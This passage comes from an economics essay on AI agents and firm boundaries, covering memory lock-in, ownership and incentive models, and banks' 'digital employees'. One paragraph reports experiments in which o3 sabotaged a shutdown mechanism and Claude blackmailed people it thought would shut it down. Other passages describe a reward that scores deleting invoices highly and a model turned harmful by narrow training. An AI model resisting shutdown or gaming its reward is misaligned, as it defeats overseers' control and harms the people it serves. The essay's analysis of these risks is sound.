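The agent's memory is the most obvious specific investment. Clerks' corrections are another, because each time a clerk overrules the agent, the company spends staff time producing an example of how it wants the work done. The company may also build custom tools that connect the agent to its accounting system and warehouse records. It may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. The resulting parameters work only in that model, although the company can use the same examples to train another. Staff also learn which instructions a model misreads and which mistakes to look for, and some of that knowledge becomes useless when the model changes.

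*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) lists similar assets for developers who offer agents through a platform, including workflows, connectors, tests, records of completed tasks and memory that users have authorized. A developer may be able to move its code easily, but much of the code's value depends on things the platform holds, such as credentials, reputation and the history of which tasks went to whom. After the developer has invested, the platform can raise fees, send it fewer tasks, restrict its data or favor an agent of its own. Xie's model is about developers, but a deployer that spends months configuring a packaged agent seems to be in much the same position.

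### What survives a change of model

There is little direct evidence on what companies pay to switch agents. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran a controlled experiment on one part of switching, moving the agent's memory to a different model. They wrote 48 artificial work histories and 160 questions about each, using random codes as answers so that no model could answer from its training data. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, stored each history both as notes in their own words and as facts in a fixed format. Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's.

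The fixed-format facts transferred almost perfectly. With the free-form notes, inheriting the other model's memory raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. The difference probably reflects how well each model took notes, since in a preliminary check Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed and Llama's kept 64.5 percent. The average loss over both directions did not exceed the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance. A company therefore needs to test the particular move it is planning rather than assume that its notes will get worse.

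When a model had only the inherited notes to work from, rewriting them did not restore its accuracy to 90 percent of what it achieved with its own notes in any of the 48 cases. When the original history was also available, rewriting restored accuracy to that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

Some losses are also easy to miss. Many agents search old documents with an embedding model, which converts text to numbers so that the search can match passages by meaning. When Goyal and Ray upgraded only half of an index to a newer embedding model, results improved by 5.0 points, compared with 11.9 for a full upgrade, and the system produced no error message.

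These were small models and artificial histories, and stronger models would probably take fuller notes. But no model can recover a fact that is missing from everything it inherits, so the advice to keep the original records should hold for stronger models too.

Instructions are easier to move between agents than memory is. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for mobile-network research, keeps its instructions in plain text files and reports that agent products are converging on shared conventions for such files. Changing the underlying agent then mostly means pointing the new one to those files. By contrast, *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports that when developers use several coding agents on the same code, their preferences and the agents' learned repair strategies are scattered across the tools' separate memories.

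Agents may also do the migration themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they can translate data formats and test the new connections, which eliminates lock-in that consists only of migration labor. In the invoice example, a rival's agent might read three years of invoices and corrections overnight, and the $12,000 switching cost might fall to the cost of checking the result. This is plausible and would remove most of the vendor's leverage, but it requires the manufacturer to have those records and the right to hand them over. Ownership of the records therefore matters more as migration gets cheaper.

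*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) warns that a portable agent may move to an environment with weaker security than the one it left.

### Ownership as a fallback

Hold-up explains why a company might buy a specialized supplier, but if it were the only problem, every company with such a supplier should own it. Economists had no good explanation of why a company might not buy its supplier until Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published one in 1986. Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990.

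Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract requires coal but can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter, and the mine demands a high price for cleaner coal. If the plant owned the mine, it could order the cleaner coal and replace a manager who refused, which would give it more incentive to invest. But the mine's manager would then need the plant's permission to try any new idea and would expect the plant to take part of the gain, so the manager would have less reason to look for improvements.

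The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) sets out the formal version, which runs in four steps:

1. The parties decide who will own the asset.
2. Each party invests at its own expense. The contract can't specify the investment, because a court couldn't tell, for example, how carefully a clerk had corrected an agent.
3. The parties bargain over the value they have created. Each gets what it could earn alone, plus half of the extra value from staying together.
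4. Because both sides foresee this bargain in step 2, each invests only as much as its own expected share makes worthwhile.

The parties stay together in the model, but ownership still affects how they split the value because it determines what each could do if they separated.

Suppose the manufacturer spends i on teaching a vendor's agent, and the teaching creates a joint value of 20√i, with both amounts in hundreds of dollars. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The net gain, 20√i − i, is largest when the slope of the value, 10/√i, equals 1, which happens at i = 100. At that point the manufacturer spends $10,000 to create $20,000 of value, a net gain of $10,000.

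If the vendor owns the memory, the manufacturer would keep nothing on leaving. It expects half of the joint value, or 10√i, so it stops teaching when its marginal return, 5/√i, falls to 1. That gives i = 25 and a net gain of only 75.

If the manufacturer owns the memory and four fifths of the memory's value would survive a move to another vendor, the manufacturer's fallback is 16√i. It also gets half of the remaining 4√i, for a total of 18√i. It therefore invests 81, and the net gain is 99.

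Owning the memory helps even if it is only partly portable. If a fraction k of its value survives a move, the net gain in this example is 100 − 25(1 − k)². Memory that is half portable yields 93.75, three quarters of the possible improvement over 75. If k is zero, as when only one vendor's model can use the manufacturer's notes, owning the memory changes nothing. Hart makes the same observation about the mine, which is hardly worth buying if only the present manager can run it.

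The vendor may invest too, for example by having its engineers adapt the agent to pump-trade invoices. Suppose this work adds 20√j in value for a cost of j. If the vendor owns the memory, it can get four fifths of that value from other customers, and it invests 81. If the manufacturer owns the memory, the vendor has no fallback and invests 25. The two forms of ownership then give the same total.

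| Who owns the memory | Manufacturer invests | Vendor invests | Total net gain | Total if the vendor's work adds only 10√j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 81 | 25 | 174 | 117.75 |
| Vendor | 25 | 81 | 174 | 99.75 |
| Best possible | 100 | 100 | 200 | 125 |

(In the last column's case, the vendor invests a quarter of the amounts shown.) The theory's main practical rule is that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more. The manufacturer should therefore own the memory when the vendor's work adds less, and the vendor should own it when the manufacturer's teaching adds less. The manufacturer's investment probably matters more for learning the supplier habits of one pump manufacturer, while the vendor's probably matters more for learning to read a badly scanned invoice.

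The vendor may still not agree. In the example with only the manufacturer's teaching, the vendor receives 50 when it owns the memory and only 18 when it doesn't, even though the total is larger in the second case. The manufacturer gains 56 from ownership, so it could pay the vendor between 32 and 56 units up front, or $3,200 to $5,600, and leave both better off. Without such a payment, or a competitor offering better terms, the vendor has no reason to give up ownership.

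Xie finds that a platform may sometimes offer portability without being paid for it. In Xie's model, each developer's work also makes other agents on the platform more useful, so the platform earns something from the extra investment that portability encourages. A right to leave also lets the platform adjust its fees when its costs change, which a promise to hold fees fixed would not. The drawbacks Xie identifies are that rivals gain from investment they did not pay for, private data is put at risk, and task records may no longer be accurate once the underlying model changes.

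Only one party can own a mine, and Hart and Moore concluded that joint ownership is inefficient because it lets each side block the other. The theory needs some adjustment for files, because two companies can each keep a copy of an agent's memory. If each copy protected only its holder's contribution, both sides would invest 81 and the total would reach 198. But a full copy also contains the other side's contribution. If the vendor can sell the manufacturer's lessons to competing pump makers, the vendor's fallback improves with every lesson, and the manufacturer again has less reason to teach. A right to a copy therefore helps most when it comes with limits on how the other party may use its copy.

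### When knowledge can move to the center

In Hart's example, the mine manager's ideas stay in the manager's head no matter who owns the mine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens when AI turns such knowledge into data that someone else can own. Their title refers to a 1945 essay by Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because no planner can collect what people on the spot know.

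The model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a café chain with two branches. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Everyone makes investments that a contract can't specify, and they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. The result depends on coordination and autonomy. Coordination, λ, is how many times more productive an investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Autonomy, α, is the share of an investment's return that a manager could achieve without headquarters.

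To compare the two arrangements, take as one unit the return on a manager's investment when the manager works with headquarters on a single café. Some of the manager's reward is the same under either form of ownership. The rest is λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them. The central arrangement gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is larger, which means when

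λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. It can also be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' own investment matters enough. If managers could achieve a fifth of the return alone, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60 percent to guarantee that central ownership is better.

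This assumes that managers can transfer their knowledge. If each café is useless without what its manager knows, and the manager can't pass that on, owning the cafés gives headquarters no extra incentive and takes away the managers' fallback. Local ownership is then better, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of property rights. When AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the λ condition applies again.

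Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI lets headquarters process more information. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate only five of them, but about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. They predict that firms will grow larger and local managers will have less freedom. Much of their evidence comes from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

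In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, Goldfarb replies that the opposite could happen. In a franchise, much of the knowledge that is hard to write down is already at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage inventory without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do work that used to take whole departments, and sees no reason in the model for AI to spread more slowly than computers or the internet did.

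Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge moving outward, but think that central ownership will still win where branches depend heavily on each other. The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, especially how large the gains from coordination are and whose knowledge is hard to replace, which the algebra can't settle.

Applying the model to companies that buy agents from vendors is an inference, since neither paper is about them. The vendor takes the place of headquarters, and its customers take the place of the café managers. λ measures how much more a lesson is worth when the vendor combines it with lessons from other customers, and α measures what a customer could do with its own memory if it left. Pooling probably helps a great deal with reading bad scans, but it does nothing for the knowledge that a particular foundry will tolerate late payment in a bad month, which the manufacturer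 would also rather keep from its competitors. This suggests dividing the memory so that general lessons go to the vendor and company-specific ones stay with the customer. Goldfarb's argument also applies, since competing vendors and open models could give customers most of what a vendor knows.

The model assumes that the parties jointly choose the form of ownership that creates the most value. This assumption fits vendors less well, because a small manufacturer that accepts a vendor's standard terms does not choose jointly, and the vendor may own the memory simply because it wrote the contract.

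### Permission to act in other companies' systems

A deployer that owns everything its agent has learned may still depend on outsiders for access. Suppose the manufacturer's largest steel supplier posts its invoices only on an online portal, and the manufacturer wants its agent to log in with a clerk's account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether the agent may do so. This question is narrower than who owns the portal or its data, because the clerk is already entitled to do everything the agent would do. The only issue is whether software may do it on the clerk's behalf.

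In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each make investments that a contract can't specify. If the platform can refuse automated access, the user and the agent provider can't do anything together without its consent. They expect the platform to demand part of the gain later, so they invest less in the automation. A protected right to delegate gives them a fallback, so they invest more.

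The same right creates a safety problem, because the agent provider bears only part of the harm if its agent leaks other people's data, helps fraudsters or overloads the portal. Zhang and Xu propose a compromise they call certified delegation. The platform would have to admit any agent that met verifiable standards, such as clear authorization, an audit trail and respect for traffic limits, but could refuse others.

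They don't claim that one rule suits every platform. Shopping agents, as in the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, mainly save the user's time. An agent inside a messaging account also reads what other people wrote, which strengthens the case for platform control. Their simulations only illustrate the model and treat the agent provider's work on capability and safety as a single investment, so the results can't show which of the two a certification rule would improve.

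Zhang and Xu's model suggests that making an agent in-house won't remove every hold-up problem, although they don't discuss whether a company should make or buy its agent. An in-house invoice agent needs the steel supplier's permission just as much as a vendor's agent does, and a vendor could spread the cost of certification over all its customers.

### Control over a rented model

For Hart, owning an asset means holding residual control over it. When a company rents a model, the vendor owns it and so decides when to update it, when to retire it and on what terms to provide access, except where a contract or the law restricts those decisions. This is true even if the company wrote all the surrounding software and keeps the agent's memory on its own computers.

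*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* describes building software with a rented model as trading one kind of lock-in for another. The company avoids depending on a finished application but comes to depend on AI infrastructure. The paper considers this second lock-in weaker, because several providers offer comparable models and the company can take its code elsewhere. It also notes that the model provider can see the company's source code and business logic.

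A vendor's update can change how well the agent uses its existing memory without producing any error, so the deployer needs its own tests to notice. If the vendor retires a model, the deployer has to migrate on the vendor's schedule, and a company that has fine-tuned that model has to train a replacement. Losing access is the most urgent problem, because the invoices the agent processes keep arriving. The vendor then has the same leverage over the deployer that a printer has over a newspaper on the evening before an edition.

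A contract can soften all of these, for example by fixing a model version for a year, requiring six months' notice of retirement and limiting the grounds for suspension. But the vendor should keep some discretion. As Xie points out, a tool can become unsafe or an agent version can fail, and a vendor bound never to change anything couldn't respond.

A deployer can keep these decisions for itself by running an open model on its own computers. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, a deployer that does this usually gets a less capable model and waits longer for improvements. For the pump manufacturer, the fixed cost alone would probably rule this out.

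Most small deployers will therefore rent, and their protection depends mainly on how easily they can leave. The manufacturer could keep every original invoice and correction, store important facts in a fixed format, and try a sample on a second vendor's model once or twice a year. This would take a few days of staff time and show how much of the memory's value the manufacturer would keep if it switched vendors, which determines its bargaining position when its current vendor next changes its terms.

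## Instructions, incentives and work that is hard to measure

Being able to leave a vendor protects the manufacturer from price increases. It helps less against poor work, because the manufacturer will leave only if it notices that the work is poor. A company can try to get good work by giving instructions or by paying for results, and economists have theories about when each succeeds. They developed those theories for people, who tire, prefer some tasks to others and expect a wage.

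### Agreeing to take orders

A buyer of labor can fix the task in advance or pay for the right to choose it later. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) called the first a sales contract and the second an employment contract. He worked out when each is the rational choice and where the employer's authority should stop.

Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, gives a compact version. Let s be the circumstances, which nobody knows when the two sides sign, and let d be the task. The boss's payoff is U_B(s, d) and the worker's is U_E(s, d), before any money changes hands. Under a sales contract they agree on d*, the single task with the highest average total payoff. Under an employment contract the boss waits to see s and then picks d_B(s), the task with the highest payoff for the boss alone. Employment is better for the two together when

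E[U_B(s, d_B(s)) + U_E(s, d_B(s))] > E[U_B(s, d*) + U_E(s, d*)],

where E means the average over circumstances.

Suppose the pump manufacturer needs one day of clerical help a week. It won't know until that morning whether entering invoices or phoning suppliers is urgent, and the two are equally likely. The urgent job is worth $400 that day and the other $160. If either job costs the worker $120 in effort and lost time, a contract for entering invoices produces an average gain of $160 (280 − 120), while employment produces $280 (400 − 120). But if the worker dreads the phone and a day of calls costs them $440, the average gain from employment falls to $120 (400 − 280), less than the contract produces. The boss will still order the calls when they are urgent, because the wage is the same whatever the task. Employment stops being better than the contract once phoning costs the worker $240 more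 than entering invoices.

Simon's case for employment requires a buyer whose wishes change and a worker who doesn't much mind which task comes up. Unlike lock-in, it doesn't depend on relationship-specific investment.

Real jobs often include tasks that people do mind. *Submitting to Authority* (Wernerfelt 2025) shows that a fixed wage can still work for such jobs if the worker can sometimes ask to be excused. Suppose both sides expect about ten of every 100 orders to be unusually burdensome for the worker. The worker may then object ten times, and if half of all orders are valuable enough to do anyway, the boss may insist on five of those ten. Neither side can check the other's claims, but because of these limits, the worker objects and the boss insists only in the cases that matter most to them. The outcome approaches the best possible one as the blocks of orders get longer and the wait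 between orders gets shorter. Wernerfelt cites a study of 56 foremen in a car plant who turned to a new issue every 48 seconds, which suggests that a typical worker got a new order about every half hour.

An AI agent looks like an ideal employee by this test. It doesn't get bored, and its running cost depends mainly on how much computing the task takes. How well Simon's condition holds then depends on who pays for the computing. If the manufacturer pays by the token, it bears the cost of its own orders and has no reason to give wasteful ones. Under a flat subscription the vendor bears that cost, much as the clerk bears the burden of the phone calls, so the vendor has good reason to cap usage. The cap has the same function as Simon's limits on authority.

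However, the agent follows instructions because it was trained to, and it doesn't always follow them. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. They also cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences that developers can steer. A clerk's objections are fairly predictable because they concentrate on the unpleasant jobs, but an agent may depart from its instructions on a task that is no more burdensome than others. A quota of objections like Wernerfelt's therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

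### What a promise of availability costs

Simon compared employment with a sale agreed in advance, but the manufacturer could also hire a contractor each week, once it knows what it needs. In Raith's model, such a contractor adapts to changing needs as well as an employee does. The advantage of employment is that it avoids weekly bargaining, which sometimes fails even when both sides could have gained, because neither knows exactly what the work is worth to the other.

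Suppose a day's work is always worth $100 to a client and costs the worker either $20 or $80, with equal chances, and only the worker knows which. An offer of $80 always succeeds and leaves the client $20. An offer of $20 succeeds half the time and leaves $40 on average, so the client offers $20, and on half the days nobody does the work. As an employee, the worker promises to come every day. The lowest wage that keeps the promise is

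w = c̄ + (1 − δ)(c_H − c̄),

where c̄ is the worker's average cost, c_H is the highest cost, and δ is how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. The second term is the premium that makes the job worth keeping on a bad day. With δ at 0.9 the wage is $53 and the client keeps $47, which is better than bargaining. With δ at 0.6 the wage is $62 and the client keeps only $38. Employment therefore suits people who deal with each other often, because little time passes between one order and the next.

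With an AI agent, the vendor takes the worker's place in this model, but two of Raith's assumptions fit vendors badly. Raith assumes that long-term contracts are infeasible because a person can't sign away the right to quit, but a vendor can sign a two-year supply agreement that a court will enforce. Raith also assumes that workers have no savings and so can't pay in advance for a profitable position, which gives employers a motive to hire them even when this is inefficient. Vendors, by contrast, can offer a discount or a signing payment.

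Raith also finds that hiring for each job beats employment when enough workers can do the same task, as with Uber's drivers, because someone will probably accept a low price. A deployer is in a similar position when several vendors offer comparable models. Companies bundle tasks into one job because they will pay a regular wage only to someone who always has something to do, but an agent billed by the token costs nothing while idle. Most of the reasons for employing a person thus become reasons for a supply contract that guarantees capacity at a known price, and such a contract works with either an integrated or a contracted agent.

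### Paying for what someone can count

Raith assumes that the client can see what work the worker did, but often the client sees only part of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between work that the employer can measure and work that it can't. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers would put more effort into basic skills and less into curiosity, writing and creative thinking. Some would even cheat, like a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

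If measurement error and risk are set aside, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each added unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills, which are measured, is worth 10, an hour on thinking skills, which are not, is worth 15, and a teacher gives up 0.4 hours on thinking skills for each hour added on basic skills. The reward for that added hour should then be 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4. If the teacher gives up 0.8 hours, the formula gives −2, so any bonus does harm. If measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward is weaker still.

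A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. In the model, people like working up to a point, so someone on a fixed wage will do a moderate day's work and doesn't mind how the employer divides it among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce quality.

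The same reasoning links pay to ownership. A contractor who owns the equipment already has a reason to look after it, and needs strong pay for output to avoid putting too much effort into upkeep. An employee who uses the firm's equipment would neglect it if the firm paid by output. Weak incentives and close direction therefore tend to go with employer-owned tools, and strong incentives with contractor-owned tools. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30 percent of their stores. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of extra sales, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay.

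They also cite studies of electronics firms by Anderson and by Anderson and Schmittlein, which found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. Specific training, which lock-in theories predict should matter, was not significant, although confidential information was. These results are a reason to take measurement at least as seriously as lock-in. However, Gibbons notes that formal incentive contracts don't govern most employees, and that the simplest version of the theory leaves out who controls what.

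Gibbons's version can be applied to an agent's memory. Suppose a vendor can process invoices now or keep the agent's notes on suppliers accurate for later, and the two are equally valuable. If the fee reflects both, the manufacturer should own the notes. A vendor that owned them would gain from maintaining them through both the fee and ownership, and would do too much of it. If the fee reflects only the number of invoices, a vendor that doesn't own the notes has no reason to maintain them, and in Gibbons's example half the possible gain is lost. A manufacturer that wants to own the memory as protection against hold-up therefore has to pay separately for its upkeep or direct that work, rather than only paying the vendor per invoice.

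### A vendor that earns a fee for each closed ticket

Suppose the manufacturer also gets 2,000 support tickets a month from pump owners and pays an outside vendor to answer them. The vendor's agent can work quickly, at a computing cost of $0.10 per ticket, or carefully, at $0.50. Working carefully means finding the manual for the exact pump, reading its service history and passing doubtful cases to an engineer. The quick method closes 90 percent of tickets, and 80 percent of those answers are correct. The careful method closes only 80 percent, but 96 percent of those answers are correct.

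Each correct answer saves the manufacturer $6 of staff time, and each wrong one costs it $15 in repeat calls and warranty claims. After subtracting the cost of computing, the quick method is worth $3,040 a month to the two companies together, and the careful method is worth $7,256. But the quick method looks better in the monthly report because it closes 1,800 tickets, compared with 1,600 for the careful one. The report leaves out the number of wrong answers, which is 360 for the quick method and 64 for the careful one.

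| What the manufacturer pays | Vendor's profit per ticket, quick | Vendor's profit per ticket, careful | Method the vendor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per closed ticket | $0.80 | $0.30 | Quick |
| $2 per closed ticket | $1.70 | $1.10 | Quick |
| $1 per ticket received | $0.90 | $0.50 | Quick |
| Computing at cost, plus $0.50 per ticket received | $0.50 | $0.50 | Neither |
| $1 per closed ticket, minus $4 per wrong answer | $0.08 | $0.17 | Careful |

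Doubling the fee makes the problem worse, because the vendor then loses more on every ticket it passes to an engineer. A flat fee doesn't solve it either, because each extra minute of computing reduces the vendor's profit. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, may be happy to do a careful job on a fixed wage.

Paying for the computing at cost plus a fixed sum is closer to a fixed wage. The vendor then gains nothing from haste, and the manufacturer can tell it to be careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that Laffont and Tirole had similarly explained cost-plus procurement contracts as a way to protect quality. A company that rents a model and directs the agent itself gets much the same effect by paying for tokens. But the vendor has no reason to save computing, and it has a reason to use more if it earns a margin on tokens.

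Deducting money for wrong answers also works, but the manufacturer has to find them. In this example the expected deduction has to exceed $3.38 per wrong answer, so if the manufacturer checks one closed ticket in ten, it must deduct about $34 for each error it finds. At $5 a check this costs about $800 a month, well below the gain of $4,216, although the vendor would probably want a higher fixed fee. A cheaper rule is to pay only for tickets that stay closed for two weeks. That would catch mistakes customers notice quickly, but it would miss cases where the customer gives up or the pump fails in its third month.

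Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that different people do the work that is easy to measure and the work that is hard to measure. The manufacturer could pay by result for answers about delivery dates, since it can check every answer against its own records. It would keep fault diagnosis with a separate agent that its engineers direct.

### Savings that the contract allows

A vendor may also lower quality without breaching its contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny studied this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using private prisons as their example. A government can specify many things about a prison, but it can't foresee every way a contractor could cut costs. Critics feared that contractors would hire unqualified guards, which might make the prison more dangerous without violating the contract.

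In their model, whoever runs the prison can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). No court can verify either. A private contractor can make these cuts without permission and keeps all the savings, so it continues until the last dollar of effort saves one dollar, or c′(e) = 1. It should stop earlier, at c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, because the cuts also lower quality. A public manager needs approval from the government, which takes the lost quality into account. But the manager receives only part of the benefit, so looks for fewer savings of any kind, including harmless ones.

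Which arrangement is better then depends on how much quality each saving destroys. Suppose that effort costing e dollars saves 20√e dollars, and that each dollar saved lowers quality by k dollars. The contractor spends $100 on effort and saves $200. An in-house manager who keeps a quarter of the savings, net of lost quality, makes much less effort. If k is 0.2, the contractor's savings are worth $60 after subtracting lost quality and the cost of effort, and the manager's are worth $28. If k is 0.6, the contractor's are worth −$20 and the manager's $7.

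The contractor also has a stronger incentive to find improvements, because it can negotiate a higher price for them. An employee with an idea is partly replaceable and so has less power to bargain. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that contractors are generally cheaper but may deliver better or worse quality. Competition between contractors usually strengthens the case for using them.

A vendor of AI agents can make many such savings. It can send easy-looking tickets to a smaller model, let the agent consult fewer documents or reduce the time the agent spends on each answer. A contract that promises "accurate support" probably permits all of these. For questions about delivery dates, the loss of quality might be close to zero, and the manufacturer should welcome the savings. For a question about whether a pump can safely handle a corrosive liquid, k could be well above one, a case Hart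 and colleagues exclude by assumption.

With an integrated agent, the manufacturer makes these decisions itself. It keeps the whole saving and bears the whole loss of quality, so it has better incentives than either the contractor or the public manager in the economic model. This holds only for the settings the manufacturer controls, and a company that rents its AI model doesn't control all of them.

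### On-board computers in American trucking

If companies keep work inside because its quality goes unmeasured, better measurement might move it outside. Evidence from American trucking, where companies began installing on-board computers in the late 1980s, shows some work moving outside and some moving inside.

In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard examined how adopting different kinds of on-board computer between 1987 and 1997 affected whether shippers used their own trucks or hired carriers. Features that improved drivers' incentives moved hauls toward the shippers' own fleets. A record of how someone drove lets a shipper hold its own drivers to a standard. Features that helped allocate trucks moved hauls toward carriers for hire. Information about where each truck is helps a dispatcher find the next load, which is worth most to a carrier with many customers.

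Truck drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear, so they have a reason to drive gently even when nobody is watching. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that on-board computers made driver ownership less common, especially for long hauls and hauls with specialized trailers. Drivers who didn't own their trucks also drove better when the trucks had the computers. Monitoring had partly replaced ownership as a way to encourage careful driving, and Baker and Hubbard suggest that such technology may lead to fewer independent contractors and larger firms.

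Companies chose whether to install the computers, so other differences between them might explain some of the pattern. But a general trend toward larger or smaller fleets can't easily explain the split between the two kinds of feature. The split also shows that the invoice example was simplified. Easier checking always favored buying in that example because only the outside service became easier to check. A tool that makes all work easier to check also helps a company manage the work it does itself.

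For AI agents, the first kind of feature corresponds to a log showing whether the agent opened the right manual before answering. If the trucking result carries over, such logs should favor integrated agents, because the logs make close direction more effective. The second kind corresponds to software that shifts computing between customers as demand changes. It should favor vendors, because a manufacturer with 2,000 tickets a month has little computing to shift. Whether better monitoring moves work into or out of the firm will then depend on which kind of tool improves faster.

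### Paying the vendor and training the agent

The drivers in the trucking studies respond to incentives directly. Payment affects an AI agent's behavior only when the vendor changes the agent, so the effects of bad incentives can last longer. Suppose the support vendor has trained its agent on records that counted closing a ticket as success. If the manufacturer then switches to paying for computing at cost, a human team could change its habits within days, but the agent will keep closing tickets too readily until the vendor retrains it.

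Bringing the agent in-house doesn't remove the problem either. If the manufacturer's own staff adjust their agent to maximize closed tickets, they will get hasty answers even though they pay no one a fee. Training resembles very strong pay for measured work in that it favors whatever the developer's scoring method rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual remedy is to weaken incentives, but this is hard to do in training because the reward is one of the main ways a developer conveys what it wants.

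Another of their remedies carries over better to AI agents. They observe that a company can encourage a task by restricting what else a worker can do, and that such restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to run personal errands than a clerk on a fixed wage. The manufacturer could block its agent from closing any fault ticket without attaching the relevant page of the manual. That limit applies to the agent directly, regardless of who pays whom, although the agent could still attach the wrong page.

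People also do a lot of careful work that nobody measures. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, criticized explanations of organizations that rely only on agency and transaction costs, because they omit authority, coordination and identification. Identification means that employees come to treat the organization's goals as their own. This may be why many support clerks look up the manual even though their bonus depends on speed.

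In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared incomplete contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behavior in training. Law, custom and shared norms supply terms that human contracts leave unwritten. A clerk told to clear a backlog of invoices knows not to delete them, but a reward function that counts only how many invoices remain gives a high score to an agent that deletes them.

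Today's language models have learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, so they can often fill the gap. It is less certain that they will still do so after further training. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. After this training, the model also began giving terrible advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A vendor that adjusts an agent for one narrow commercial purpose could therefore change its behavior in areas that neither the vendor nor the customer thought to test.

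This complicates the hope that developers can design agents not to shirk. Getting people to work harder is often most of the problem, and a lazy clerk with a badly chosen target does limited damage. An agent that never shirks will pursue a badly chosen target through all 3,000 invoices. Hadfield and Koh treat how an agent fills gaps in its instructions as a design choice, including when it should stop and defer to a person. The invoice agent, for example, could return any invoice whose delivery record is missing. But returned invoices stay in the backlog, so the manufacturer would have to stop judging the agent by the backlog's size or count justified returns as finished work.

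## Where organizations are placing agents

The American bank Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) calls some of its AI agents digital employees. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* identifies it as the first of the world's systemically important banks to announce agents with logins, email addresses and human managers. BNY started with two kinds, one that cleans up code and one that validates payment instructions, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025) reported that the bank assigned each kind to particular teams and limited the data it could access. An agent that found a weakness in the code could write the fix, but a human manager had to approve it.

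A digital employee can be a bundle of several agents. According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), the bank gives the bundle a login and an email address so that, in the words of its chief executive, Robin Vince, "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". *The making of a frontier firm*, from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in such stories, adds that each digital employee has an avatar and an employee number. Unlike the avatar, the login, the data restrictions and the manager's approval limit what the agent can do.

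The bundling is a little surprising, because an idle agent draws no wage. BNY probably does it for administrative reasons, since a bundle with one login needs only one set of permissions and one manager.

The bank had over 100 digital employees in October 2025. By February 2026 it had 134, working beside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). That is one for every 359 people, though headcount is a poor measure of software that works around the clock. InvestmentNews also reports that the agents took over functions people had performed a year earlier. The bank told Axios that the agents will not replace its human employees. Both statements could be true if the bank moved those people to other work.

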